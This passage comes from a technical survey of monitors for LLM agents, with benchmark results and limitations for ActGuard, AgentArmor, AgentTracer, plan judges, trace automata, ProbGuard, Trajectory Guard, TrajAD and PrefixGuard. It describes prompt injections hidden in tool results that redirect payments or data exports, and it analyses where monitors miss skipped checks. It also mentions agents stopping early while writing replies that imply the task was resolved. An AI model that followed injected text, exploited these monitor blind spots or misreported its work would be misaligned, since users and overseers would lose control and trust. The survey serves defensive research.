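Plans can also stop working for ordinary reasons. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) mentions outdated interfaces and missing software packages, and concludes that general-purpose agents must be able to replan. An agent debugging a program, for instance, can't know in advance which files it will have to read or change. But if tool results can change the plan, an attacker who controls a tool result may be able to change it too. Progent, for example, passes unrestricted tool results to the language model that updates its permissions.

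Xiang and colleagues propose that a language model approve changes to the plan, seeing only short, structured descriptions of each change and no raw text from outside. This would give an attacker less room to influence the decision. Their position paper does not test this proposal. They also point out that some requests are too vague for any planner. If a user wants a summary of all "urgent" emails, only the user can decide what counts as urgent.

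### ActGuard's step-by-step predictions

In *ActGuard*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) replace the long plan with short predictions. Each time the agent writes a tool call, it also names one to three tools it will plausibly need next. It doesn't predict their arguments, because those depend heavily on a result that hasn't arrived yet. ActGuard then checks whether the next proposed call uses one of the named tools. A mismatch leads to an investigation rather than a block.

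The audit takes place before the call runs:

1. ActGuard splits all earlier tool results into short passages. If the agent didn't predict the tool, ActGuard retrieves the five passages most closely related to the call and measures how strongly each one pushed the agent towards that tool. If the agent did predict the tool, ActGuard retrieves passages that match the call's arguments, since an attacker may keep the expected tool and change only the payee.
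2. A language model, the verifier, reads the suspect passages and their neighbours, along with the user's request and the proposed call. It decides whether any passage contains an injected instruction.
3. If the verifier finds one, ActGuard masks that passage and the agent writes the call again. The new call goes through the same audit. If the verifier finds nothing, the call runs even though the agent hadn't predicted it.

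To measure the push from a passage s, ActGuard compares the proposed tool f with g, the most likely of the predicted tools:

Δ(s) = log [P(f with s) / P(f without s)] − log [P(g with s) / P(g without s)]

P is the probability that the model chooses the tool, with the passage visible or masked. (ActGuard also divides each logarithm by the length of the tool's name, so that long names don't distort the score.) Suppose the refund agent was expected to send a confirmation but proposes to export the customer list. With a certain passage visible, the export has a probability of 0.60 and the confirmation 0.20. Masking the passage changes these to 0.05 and 0.70. Then Δ = ln 12 + ln 3.5 ≈ 3.7. ActGuard sends any passage that scores above 0 to the verifier.

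On AgentDyn, the results varied a good deal between models:

| Agent's model | Successful attacks: alone | With ActGuard | Tasks completed under attack: alone | With ActGuard | Tasks completed, no attack: alone | With ActGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 2% | 35% | 48% | 47% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14% | 2% | 8% | 26% | 5% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 0% | 68% | 58% | 70% | 60% |

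With GPT-4o-mini, ActGuard blocked nearly all attacks without reducing the number of completed tasks, whereas with DRIFT the same model completed only 19% of tasks under attack. Gemini completed more tasks with ActGuard even when there were no attacks, so security can't be the only cause of the improvement. ActGuard's prompt tells the agent to keep using tools until the task is done, which may have helped. DeepSeek resisted most attacks without ActGuard, and its task completion fell by ten percentage points with it.

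The choice of verifier also affects how many tasks the agent completes. GPT-5-mini found 97% of injected passages, and 88% of the passages it reported were malicious. GPT-4o-mini found slightly more, but only 69% of its reports were correct. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent lost so much useful text that it completed 24% of tasks under attack, half as many as with GPT-5-mini.

The predictions are fairly inaccurate. Without attacks, they matched the next tool in 59% to 72% of cases, depending on the model, so a monitor that used them as a whitelist would block roughly one legitimate call in three. Plans for the whole run matched in 10% to 16% of cases without attacks and in none under attack. This comparison favours short predictions, because a plan has to get every step right. A model that predicted each step correctly 66% of the time, independently of the others, would get a whole seven-step run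 right about 5% of the time.

Much of the protection comes from the check on arguments. When Wang, Gu and colleagues removed it, the share of attacks that succeeded on the everyday tasks rose from 3% to 24.5%.

ActGuard looks for malicious text, so it doesn't catch the agent's own mistakes. If the refund agent skips the policy check and proposes a payment, the verifier finds no injected instruction and the payment goes ahead.

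### Rebuilding dependencies from the trace

A monitor can trace where each action came from instead of predicting the agent's actions. *AgentArmor* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to infer which earlier text led the agent to choose a tool and which text supplied each argument. It records these links in a graph and labels the data by how confidential and how trustworthy it is. Before a tool call runs, fixed rules check the graph. They can stop a payment, for example, if the payee came from an untrusted web page.

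On AgentDojo, AgentArmor reduced successful attacks from 41% to 3%, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 73% to 72%. With GPT-4o as the agent, it stopped 93% of the attacks that would have succeeded and wrongly stopped 2% of harmless cases. It ends the run when it finds an attack, so the user's task goes unfinished.

AgentArmor's weak point is a request to follow instructions found elsewhere, such as those in a file of notices from a landlord. AgentArmor then treats the file as a legitimate source of instructions, including any that an attacker has added. Operators can forbid the agent to take instructions from files. In the experiments, this restriction caught more attacks but also blocked more legitimate work.

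*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a system for investigations after an incident, works out what the user authorised by combining the request with general knowledge about operations. Someone who asks the agent to send a report has implicitly allowed it to find and read the report first. If a user writes "pay the bill in bill.txt", the file may supply the payee and the amount but no new tasks. AgentTracer then checks whether each action, its target and its conditions fall within that authorisation.

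It starts from a suspicious call and traces unauthorised actions back through the log to the text that triggered them. It found the right entry point in 94% of 600 attacks, among 9,000 unrelated calls. In a separate test on 100 attacks, accuracy fell from 91% to 64% when a language model judged the actions directly, without the structured description of what the user had authorised.

Yao and colleagues also examined 100 runs without any injection. These contained 394 links, each representing an action, and AgentTracer flagged 38 of them. On manual review, 25 were real departures from the request and 13 were false alarms. Comparing actions with the request can therefore also reveal departures that no attacker caused. But the method needs a record of the agent's reasoning, which not every system keeps.

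### The agent's own plan

Many agents write a plan before they act, and a monitor can check their actions against it. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) do this in *What is Your Agent's GPA?* with their Goal-Plan-Action framework, a set of specialised language-model judges that read finished traces. A plan-adherence judge checks whether the agent carried out each step of its plan, including any revised plan. A separate judge rates the quality of the plan, because an agent can follow every step of a bad one. Other judges assess, for example, the choice of tools and the logic of each step.

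The judges were tested on a system in which a manager agent plans research tasks and delegates searches to a second agent. Human experts had marked 281 errors in 59 test traces. Together, the judges identified 95% of these errors and located 86%. A single general-purpose judge at best identified 55% and located 49%.

| Judge | Annotated errors of this kind | Recall | Precision | Same score level as a human |
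|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan adherence | 65 | 89% | 52% | 86% |
| Plan quality | 14 | 71% | 37% | 69% |

The last column shows how often the judge and a human annotator assigned a trace to the same score level, out of three. Plan adherence is easier to judge than plan quality because it mostly involves comparing two texts. The true precision of both judges is probably higher than the table suggests, because Jia and colleagues noticed that the experts had missed some errors, and judges' correct detections of these were counted as false alarms. The figures for plan quality are very uncertain because they are based on only 14 errors.

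Unlike the injection defences, the adherence judge looks for missing steps. If the refund agent's plan includes a policy check and the trace doesn't, the judge should report the missing check. But if the agent wrote or revised its plan after reading an attacker's text, adherence to that plan is no reassurance. Some agents also leave no plan in the trace. For this reason, Jia and colleagues couldn't use the plan judges on two of the three systems they studied, a coding agent and a commercial data-analysis agent.

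### Steps that the plan leaves out

A customer's request for a refund doesn't include an instruction to check the refund policy. A planner that is given only the request and the tools might therefore expect V L R C, with no policy check (P). If the monitor works like PlanGuard, it allows the faulty run V L R C and blocks the correct run V L P R C, because the policy tool isn't in the expected set. In IPIGuard, the agent could add the check during the run, since the check only reads data, but nothing would require the agent to add it.

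Even a complete plan doesn't help a monitor catch missing steps if the monitor never looks for them. PlanGuard, ActGuard and AgentArmor examine each call the agent proposes, so they have nothing to examine if the refund agent stops before sending the confirmation. IPIGuard does better here because the agent works through every node of the graph.

A monitor still couldn't treat every step in IPIGuard's graph as required. The planning prompt tells the model to include every tool that might provide relevant information, because the agent may not be able to add it later. Some planned lookups will therefore be unnecessary, and a monitor that flagged every skipped lookup would raise false alarms.

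AgentTracer comes closer to detecting a missing check. Its knowledge base can include the confirmations required for each type of operation, so it can flag a payment that lacks one. But that requirement comes from the people who built the knowledge base, not from the user.

In customer service, another reason not to rely on the request is that a customer who asks for a refund may not be entitled to it, and may prefer that the agent skip the policy check. Injection defences are designed on the assumption that the user is trustworthy and the danger lies in outside data. A plan derived from the request can therefore protect the customer from a malicious web page, but the shop has to supply the policy check, either as a rule for the monitor or as trusted background for the planner.

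## Can normal behaviour be learned from past runs?

A program can learn much of an agent's normal behaviour from past runs, including steps that a customer's request doesn't mention. For example, if a shop's agents usually check the refund policy before paying a refund, the program can learn this from their traces without anyone writing it down as a rule. Models learned this way are good at detecting unfamiliar steps and steps in the wrong order, but much less reliable at detecting missing steps.

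Nobody has to label deviations either. The operator collects recorded runs, assumes that most of them are sound and fits a model to them. The monitor then scores each new run by how badly it fits the model. To set the alarm threshold, the operator scores some sound runs left out of the fitting and picks a score that only, say, 10% of them exceed. Some researchers fit the model to every run they have, while others use only successful runs, which operators can often identify from what happened afterwards.

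### An automaton built from traces

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, turn a collection of runs into a finite-state automaton, a diagram of states joined by arrows that show which activity can come next. Their program works in four steps:

1. Fixed rules turn each message into an activity. If the message contains a tool call, the activity is usually the tool's name.
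2. The program stores all runs in a prefix tree, where runs with the same beginning share a branch. The two valid refund runs, V L P R C and L V P R C, differ from the first step, so their tree has eleven states including the start.
3. It merges all states that the same activity leads to. The refund tree shrinks to six states, one for the start and one for each activity.
4. It deletes any transition that occurred only once, unless that was the only way out of a state.

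The finished automaton records which activities have directly followed which others. Forrest and colleagues stored similar information for Unix programs, but also recorded which calls occurred a few positions apart.

Cho and colleagues applied the method to twelve public datasets of coding, web browsing, desktop work and customer service. The automata had 7 to 43 states, and each took about a tenth of a second or less to build. Replay fitness, here the share of a run's steps that the automaton can follow, averaged at least 0.997 on runs not used to build it.

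High fitness means little by itself, because an automaton that allowed every possible order would score 1. The team therefore also replayed random sequences of activities and real runs whose steps had been shuffled. On the datasets tested, the automata rejected all of the random sequences and at least 99.9% of the shuffled runs.

On τ²-bench, one automaton built from the runs of four language models could follow each model's runs completely. The tools and tasks seem to determine which steps can follow each other more than the choice of model does. (Whether a monitor's alarm threshold also carries over to another deployment is a separate question.)

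### The surprise score

An automaton that only accepts or rejects treats a transition it has seen twice like one it has seen a thousand times. A surprise score uses the counts as well. Cho and colleagues estimate the probability of activity a after activity q as

P(a | q) = (times a followed q + 1) / (times anything followed q + number of activities)

and define the surprise as −log₂ P, measured in bits. Suppose 100 past refund runs reached the order lookup (L), and then continued as follows:

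| Step after L | Times seen | Estimated probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| V (identity check) | 90 | 91/105 | 0.2 bits |
| P (policy check) | 8 | 9/105 | 3.5 bits |
| R (refund) | 2 | 3/105 | 5.1 bits |
| C (confirmation) | 0 | 1/105 | 6.7 bits |
| L (another lookup) | 0 | 1/105 | 6.7 bits |

Adding one to every count ensures that a step that has never occurred doesn't get a probability of zero and an infinite surprise. It also makes the score depend on the amount of data. If only five runs had reached L and all had continued with V, a refund at that point would have a probability of 1/10 and a surprise of only 3.3 bits.

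The steps' scores still have to be combined into one score for the run. An average hides a single odd step in a long run. If 49 steps have a surprise of 0.2 bits and one has 5.1, the average is only 0.3. The highest score reflects the odd step, but longer runs are more likely to have a high score by chance because they contain more steps. Cho and colleagues compute both the average and the highest score.

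### From unusual runs to failed runs

Replay fitness predicts which runs fail only about as well as chance, with an AUROC of about 0.5. On τ²-bench, automata built separately from successful and failed runs had the same structure. The runs differed only in how often agents took each transition.

Cho and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on more detailed features. For each state, these include the number of visits during the run, the length of the messages and the number of errors. Five more features come from the surprise scores. On nine datasets, the classifier predicted failure with an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.94, with the highest on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench.

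The classifier learned from runs labelled as successes or failures, so an operator without labels could not expect its 0.94. The team also tested a score that needs no failure labels and combines rejected steps, unusual patterns of visits, unusual endings, excessive looping and unusual length. Its AUROC was 0.75 on runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, and 0.65 on SWE-smith, a synthetic set of coding runs. The classifier reached 0.80 and 0.70, so labels seem to add only about 0.05 on these datasets. Run length alone reached 0.66 on SWE-agent.

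High precision and recall can be misleading when most runs fail. One simple live monitor flagged SWE-agent runs that kept returning to earlier states, on average 32% of the way through. It predicted failure with 86% precision and 96% recall. But 84% of all the runs failed, so flagging every run would have given 84% precision and 100% recall.

### Omissions that leave no unusual step

Suppose the automaton has learned from many copies of the two valid refund runs and nothing else. It then gives these verdicts:

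| Run | Fault | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| V L R C | No policy check | Rejected, because R has never followed L |
| V L P R R C | Refund paid twice | Rejected, because R has never followed R |
| L P R C | No identity check | Accepted |
| V P R C | No order lookup | Accepted |
| V L P R | No confirmation | Accepted |

L P R C passes because each pair of neighbouring steps occurs in some valid run. L comes first in L V P R C, and P follows L in V L P R C. The automaton's state records only the latest step, so when the agent reaches P, the state doesn't show whether V happened.

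The surprise score doesn't solve this. With the counts above, a policy check straight after the lookup scores 3.5 bits whether or not the agent verified the customer earlier. A threshold low enough to catch L P R C at that step would also flag the valid run V L P R C.

The problem arises because V and L can come in either order. If every past run had started with V, a run starting with L would immediately look unusual. The partial order prevents false alarms in trace alignment, but it makes omissions harder to detect with a model that has a one-step memory.

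V L P R passes because the automaton accepts the beginning of any valid run, so stopping early never counts against a run. A monitor can partly correct for this by learning how runs usually end, as the score without failure labels does.

Cho and colleagues measured the blind spot by altering held-out runs one step at a time. On seven datasets, the automata rejected 90% to 100% of runs with an inserted step and 93% to 100% of runs with two neighbouring steps swapped. They rejected fewer runs with a deleted step, from 61% on the telecom tasks to 98%. The program removed arbitrary steps, so these figures don't show how often an automaton would miss a skipped safety check.

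Other methods that learn from sound runs have similar trouble. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied customer-service runs in which most failures were omissions of a particular kind: the agent gave up and handed over the task unfinished. They compared several detectors on 660 runs, of which 64 had succeeded:

| Detector | AUROC |
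|---|---|
| Rarity of the run's transitions compared with successful runs | 0.62 |
| Detection of repeated cycles | 0.67 |
| Number of steps | 0.72 |
| Distance of the model's internal activations from those in successful runs | 0.79 |

Counting steps worked better than either analysis of the run's structure. Naagarajan and Streif explain that leaving out a step barely changes a run's structure, since the remaining steps look like ordinary tool use. They had to rebuild both structural detectors, so the original versions might do better. Even the best detector in the table would produce mostly false alarms in normal use. When it wrongly flags 10% of successful runs, only 25% of its alarms are correct if 5% of runs fail, and 6% if 1% do. It also requires access to the model's internals, which commercial providers rarely give.

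*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) found that monitors fitted to healthy runs missed agents that quietly stopped early. A five-line check caught all seven such cases by testing only whether the last step was empty or a tool call with no answer after it.

### How much history does a model need?

For the refund agent, remembering the previous two steps is enough to detect the missing identity check. In the run L P R C, the agent does P straight after an opening L, whereas only V ever follows an opening L in valid runs.

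A model with a two-step memory can miss a skipped step in a slightly larger procedure. Suppose the agent must also check the delivery status (D), and V, L and D can come in any order before P. The run L D P R C skips V, but P also follows L and D in the valid run V L D P R C, so the model accepts it. A model with a three-step memory would reject it. In general, if n steps can come in any order, the model needs a memory of n steps to always detect a missing one.

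A longer memory requires far more data. The telecom tasks have 42 activities, which allow 1,764 combinations of two steps and about 74,000 of three. Most never occur, and many of the others are so rare that their estimated probabilities are unreliable, which makes some valid runs appear unusual. In the coding datasets, 82% of runs followed a path that no other run took, so a monitor that accepted only complete sequences from past runs would flag most valid runs.

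Cho and colleagues saw this effect when they tried RPNI, an older algorithm that merges far fewer states if it has no examples of invalid runs. On the retail tasks of τ²-bench, RPNI produced an automaton with 14,249 states that could follow only 84% of the steps in new runs. Their own automaton had 19 states and could follow every step.

They also measured how uncertain the next activity is when the model knows the last few:

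| Steps remembered | SWE-agent | SWE-smith |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.16 bits | 1.98 bits |
| 1 | 1.06 bits | 0.63 bits |
| 2 | 0.80 bits | 0.55 bits |
| 3 | 0.79 bits | 0.55 bits |

One step of memory removes more than half of the uncertainty, and adding a third step removes almost no more. Using two steps instead of one in the surprise features reduced the average AUROC for predicting failure by 0.021.

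That is a good argument for using a short memory to predict the next step, but a weaker one for using it to catch missing steps. These figures are averages over all steps, and most steps depend mainly on what has just happened. Some depend on much earlier steps, such as a refund that requires an identity check, which could be twenty steps back, but these cases are too rare to affect the average much.

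A better solution is to record particular facts instead of a fixed number of steps. If the state includes whether identity has been verified, that fact stays available for the whole run.

### ProbGuard and the chance of staying safe

ProbGuard, a 2025 monitor, builds its states from such facts. In one household example, the agent must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. The relevant facts are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed. Each combination of true and false values is a state, so three facts give at most eight states.

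ProbGuard uses recorded runs to estimate how likely the agent is to move from one state to another. Its model is a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. ProbGuard then calculates the probability that the run will never reach an unsafe state. If this probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard halts the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. In another kitchen example, the estimate was 0.86, below the threshold of 0.9, so ProbGuard warned the agent before it left.

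The same calculation works for refunds. Suppose that while the customer is unverified, the agent's next step verifies the customer 90% of the time, issues the refund 2% of the time and does something else 8% of the time. The agent may do something else several times before it either verifies or pays, so the chance that it eventually pays an unverified customer is

0.02 / (1 − 0.08) ≈ 0.022

and the chance of staying safe is about 0.978. The estimate is only as good as the choice of facts. If the agent now checks the policy, the state doesn't change and the estimate stays at 0.978, although an agent that has just checked the policy is probably about to pay. Adding "policy checked" to the facts would fix this, but every added fact can double the number of states.

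A person must also write the rule that defines the unsafe state. ProbGuard then learns from past runs how likely the agent is to break that rule.

The developers tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. They measured how long before a collision or traffic violation the first warning came, in seven simulated scenarios:

| Intervene if the chance of staying safe is below | Warning time | False-alarm rate on safe runs |
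|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.8 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.0 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.8 to 38.7 seconds | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.7 seconds, came at a threshold that also flagged every safe run, so it has no practical value. At the threshold that gave no false alarms, four of the seven warnings came at least six seconds ahead and the other three less than a second ahead.

The household test used an agent built on GPT-4o-mini:

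| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | | 41% | 59% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29% | 49% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21% | 41% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5% | 20% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 3% | 10% |
| Warn in the prompt | 0.9 | 14% | 48% |

Halting at the strictest threshold prevented nearly all unsafe behaviour, but the agent completed only about a sixth as many tasks as before. A warning at the same threshold prevented about two thirds of the unsafe runs and preserved 80% of the completed tasks. It also led to fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than halting at 0.5. Compared with halting at 0.3, it led to half as many unsafe runs and almost as many completed tasks. This fits the results for Agent-C, where the checks interfered much less with the agent's work when the model could replace a rejected call.

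ProbGuard has a mathematical guarantee on the accuracy of its estimates, but the experiments don't meet the guarantee's conditions. The developers recorded 30 runs for each task or scenario. They would have needed at least 530 to be 95% confident that a household estimate is within ten percentage points of the truth.

Cho and colleagues compared ProbGuard with their own classifier on five datasets. ProbGuard's average AUROC for predicting failure was 0.64, compared with 0.82 for the classifier. Because they had no suitable facts for these datasets, they used the latest activity as the state. This removes the long memory that distinguishes ProbGuard, so the comparison gives little indication of how ProbGuard would perform with well-chosen facts.

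### Trajectory Guard and the match between task and steps

Neither approach described so far uses the wording of the task. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trains a small neural network to judge whether a sequence of steps fits the request and whether the steps make sense as a sequence.

The network turns the request into a list of 128 numbers, and turns the sequence of steps into another. During training, it learns to place each request close to its own steps and far from the steps of other requests. It also learns to reconstruct the original steps from their 128 numbers, which works well for familiar kinds of sequence and badly for strange ones. The training objective is

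total loss = matching loss + 0.5 × reconstruction loss

Advani trained the network on 5,752 correct sequences of steps. For testing, GPT-5 inserted one to three unsuitable steps into other correct sequences. In one example, an agent that should look up new music releases and a rock chart also closes the music app and opens a podcast app.

The main measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high. Trajectory Guard's F1 was 0.88 on one dataset and 0.94 on the other. In a separate validation test, F1 was 0.92 with both parts of the network, 0.82 with matching alone and 0.75 with reconstruction alone. Gemini Flash 1.5, used as a judge, did slightly better than Trajectory Guard on the combined test data (0.95 against 0.92), but took about 600 milliseconds per sequence instead of 32.

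The F1 score drops from 0.96 on sequences of two to five steps to 0.87 on those of eleven or more. Advani attributes this drop to the fixed size of the summary, which uses 128 numbers to represent a sequence of any length. Many of the agent runs in the other studies are much longer than eleven steps.

The tests have other weaknesses:

- GPT-5 only received instructions to insert steps, so the results show nothing about missing ones. V L R C suits a refund request about as well as V L P R C does.
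- Advani used GPT-5's altered sequences to choose the alarm threshold as well as to test the monitor. The threshold may therefore suit GPT-5's idea of a deviation better than real ones, a risk of circularity that Advani acknowledges.
- Nearly half of the synthetic test sequences were deviations. The reported precision and recall imply a false-alarm rate of about 5%, so if only 5% of runs were bad, about half of the alarms would be false.

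Advani also tested the monitor on two outside collections, where it flagged 86% of 3,802 attack runs and 92% of 184 failed runs by groups of agents. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), a comparison of such tests, points out that these collections contain no harmless runs. A monitor that flagged every run would therefore have scored 100% on both.

A related method looks for the faulty step in a run that has already failed. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on a language model's internal activations during 100 successful runs. The network learns how those activations usually change over a run, and the method flags the steps that deviate most as the likely faults. Its F1 score was 20 points higher than that of prompted language models on failed runs from the same source as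 the training runs, and 7 points higher on failed runs from other sources. But it can't replace a monitor that detects whether a run went wrong.

### When skipping a check is normal

The most serious objection to all these methods is that they learn what agents usually do, including shortcuts that can be common even in successful runs.

A model learned from past runs can even flag a proper check as an anomaly. In *Your Agent Has a Genome*, Deng (2026) sorted the steps of 347 runs from a working agent system into exploring, planning, executing and verifying. The agent succeeded in 92.5% of the runs. After a step that changed something, the next step was another change in 68% of cases and a verification in 2.1%. A surprise score learned from these runs would therefore be 5.6 bits for the verification and 0.6 bits for another change. Deng found the same shortage of checks in 2,000 runs of SWE-agent.

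These figures don't prove that the agent should have verified more often. Some changes need no check, and some checks may have come a few steps later, although verification made up only 3.3% of all steps. All 20 runs in which a check directly followed a change succeeded, but this could be due to chance. With a success rate of 92.5%, 20 randomly chosen runs would all succeed about one time in five.

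Operators can reduce the problem by checking past runs against written rules before training on them. If they remove every run in which the agent gave a refund without a policy check, the model can't learn that shortcut. However, faults that the rules don't cover will remain in the training data.

A person can also inspect what a small automaton has learned. In the surprise example, agents paid the refund straight after the lookup in two of 100 runs. Cho and colleagues' program deletes only transitions that occurred once, so it would keep this one and accept V L R C. Someone who knows the refund policy could find the arrow from L to R in a six-state diagram and delete it. L P R C, which skips the identity check, is harder to rule out because each of its arrows also belongs to a valid run. Trajectory Guard has no arrows to inspect, so its operator would have to test it on faulty runs to find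 such mistakes.

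## Does it help to train on failed runs or to ask a language model?

Both help, but each has drawbacks. A detector trained on failed runs learns to recognise the kinds of failure in its training data, which may not include skipped steps. A language model given the written procedure can find skipped steps without training, but it costs more per step and its verdicts can change from one test to the next.

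Researchers get examples of failure in two ways. They can plant errors in correct runs, so they know where each error is. Or they can collect real runs with their final outcomes, which takes less work but only shows whether each run failed.

### Planting errors in sound runs

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, planted errors on a large scale. They started with 37,625 expert runs in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web navigation and simulated physical environments, and had a language model remove those with incoherent reasoning. Their method, called perturb-and-complete, then works in three steps:

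1. A program chooses a step, preferably in the middle of the run, and changes it to contain an error.
2. A language model writes the rest of the run so that it follows from the error.
3. The program labels the run as anomalous and records the position of the changed step.

The errors are of three types, in roughly equal numbers. In a task failure, the agent reasons badly or makes a wrong call, such as refunding the wrong order. In a process inefficiency, it completes the task with loops or detours. In an unwarranted continuation, it keeps going although the task is impossible or already finished.

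This produced 31,742 faulty runs. Liu and colleagues paired each one with its original to make TrajBench, a dataset of 63,484 runs. People who reviewed 500 samples agreed with the type of error in 96% of cases and with its position in 95%.

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to read a run, give a verdict and identify the first wrong step. They compared the result, TrajAD, with small general models that had no such training:

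| Model | Precision | Recall | Macro-F1 | Error located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrajAD | 83% | 82% | 82% | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79% | 69% | 70% | 6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 70% | 68% | 6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 69% | 65% | 64% | 9% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 68% | 28% | 31% | 3% |

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for anomalous and sound runs. In the last column, an answer counts only if the model names the right step and describes the error in words that resemble the reference answer. Liu and colleagues added the wording condition because models could reach about 71.5% on the step number alone, often by guessing. The condition may also favour TrajAD, which learned in training what the reference answers look like.

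Some of what TrajAD learned carries over to new kinds of task. When Liu and colleagues left the simulated physical tasks out of the training data, its macro-F1 on those tasks fell only from 84% to 83%, but the share of errors it located fell from 53% to 38%. A larger model, a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, didn't help, reaching a macro-F1 of only 79%.

Locating the error is meant to let the agent resume from there. TrajAD would check the run at fixed intervals, return the agent to the state before the first wrong step and have it try again. Liu and colleagues describe this rollback but didn't test it. TrajAD locates only about half of the errors, so the rollback would often return the agent to the wrong point. The software must also be able to undo the agent's actions, which it can do for a file edit but often not for a payment.

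### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

Researchers plant errors because labelled real ones are scarce. *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark that plants faults in real runs for this reason, accepts a planted fault only if it passes five tests:

- The fault corresponds to a documented type of failure.
- A simple detector can't find it just from the way it was planted.
- The altered runs remain statistically comparable to the clean ones.
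- The labels don't depend on any detector.
- People confirm that the fault is real.

The human review of TrajBench addresses the last of these, but perturb-and-complete could have trouble with the second and third. A language model writes the end of each altered run, while the sound run keeps its original ending. A detector could therefore learn to recognise that model's style instead of the error, and reviewing the labels wouldn't reveal this.

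Real faults can also differ in kind from planted ones. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for agents that trace the causes of data faults, compared 258 results on planted faults with 60 results on ten real incidents. The two sets shared no fault types, and nearly all the real faults were logic errors with no visible symptom. GPT-5 found the cause of 43% of the planted faults and 70% of the real ones, while GPT-4o-mini found 11% and 10%. The three models tested ranked in the same order on both sets, so planted faults may be good enough for choosing between detectors even when they give the wrong success rate.

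In Mohammadi's support-desk experiment, planted faults were easier to find than those that occurred naturally. A judge that checked every step flagged 44 of 50 planted early stops. When a language model drove the agent, 13 of 60 runs stopped early, and the same judge flagged only six of them. In the seven runs the judge missed, the agent looked up the order and then wrote a reply that sounded like a resolution, which never happened in the runs with planted faults. Dubey's monitors likewise detected many planted faults but ranked naturally occurring failures no better than chance.

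TrajBench also makes the task look easier than it is because half of its runs are anomalous. The precision and recall in the table imply that TrajAD flags about 17% of sound runs. If only 500 of 10,000 runs (5%) were bad, TrajAD would catch about 412 of them but also flag about 1,615 sound runs, so only about one alarm in five would be correct. The share of correct alarms could be even lower in practice, because the sound runs in TrajBench are expert runs that a model had already screened. Ordinary successful runs contain more of the harmless detours that TrajAD learns to flag.

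None of the three error types covers a run that skips a required step but otherwise succeeds, so TrajAD has no obvious way to learn that V L R C, the refund without a policy check, is faulty. Someone could add such examples by deleting steps from sound runs, but they would first need to know which steps are required.

### Learning from the outcomes of real runs

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor on real runs, labelled by whether each one succeeded in the end, rather than on runs with planted errors. The monitor sees only the prefix of a run, meaning the steps so far, and estimates the probability that the run will end in failure within a chosen number of steps, called the horizon.

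The training labels come from each run's outcome. With a horizon of three, the last four prefixes of every failed run count as risky, and all other prefixes count as safe. With an unlimited horizon, every prefix of a failed run counts as risky.

For each step, a fixed program extracts details such as the action, the tool, its arguments and the result. The monitor turns this record into word frequencies and assigns it to one of 16 event types, or 32 for the largest dataset. It learns whichever grouping best predicts failure, so one type may include several different tools. A recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of earlier events, then updates the estimated risk of failure after each step.

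Huang and colleagues set the alarm threshold on separate successful runs, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 10%. Here are the results for the shortest horizon and the unlimited one:

| Benchmark | Recall: 3 steps | False alarms | Lead | Recall: unlimited | False alarms | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (web browsing) | 51% | 7% | 4% | 66% | 9% | 40% |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 99.7% | 12% | 17% | 88% | 11% | 55% |
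| SkillsBench (varied tasks) | 74% | 9% | 6% | 70% | 10% | 56% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 96% | 10% | 22% | 88% | 11% | 62% |

Lead is the share of the run left at the first alarm, averaged over all failed runs, with missed failures counted as zero. In a 15-step run, a lead of 17% is about two and a half steps. Averaged over all horizons tested, recall ranged from 56% on WebArena to 93% on τ²-bench, and lead ranged from 15% to 39%.

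Recall alone would be misleading here because it doesn't measure how early a warning comes. A much simpler statistical method, based on how often each kind of step had occurred, warned of every failure on three of the benchmarks, but on average only 4% to 8% of the run remained, which gave little time to act.

Every task in Huang and colleagues' test data also appeared in the training data, and they didn't measure performance on new tasks or new agents. Many runs also failed: 34% on τ²-bench and 68% to 78% on the other three. If only 5% of runs failed, about 30% of the alarms on τ²-bench would be correct with the three-step horizon.

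### An automaton that shows where runs diverge

Staff can't see from a risk score what went wrong. Huang and colleagues therefore build a small automaton from the same event types. They arrange the training runs in a prefix tree and merge two points if similar shares of runs fail soon after each, and if the shares are also similar after every event that can follow both. The automata in *PrefixGuard* had 5 to 32 states on average, depending on the benchmark and horizon, and kept about 91% of the neural network's score for ranking risky prefixes.

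In one example, two agents tried to help a customer whose phone couldn't send picture messages. Both runs began with the same events. One agent then changed the phone's network mode from 2G and restored the service. The other called a tool that wasn't available, repeated earlier repairs and handed the case over at step 20 with the phone still on 2G. The neural network first raised an alarm at step 13, when the automaton also entered a high-risk state. Staff could compare the two paths to see which repair the failed run lacked.

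The automaton is less useful for raising alarms. On WebArena it never raised one, because 11% to 46% of successful runs passed through its riskiest state. Any threshold low enough to flag that state would have exceeded the 10% limit on false alarms.

### Failed runs and broken procedures

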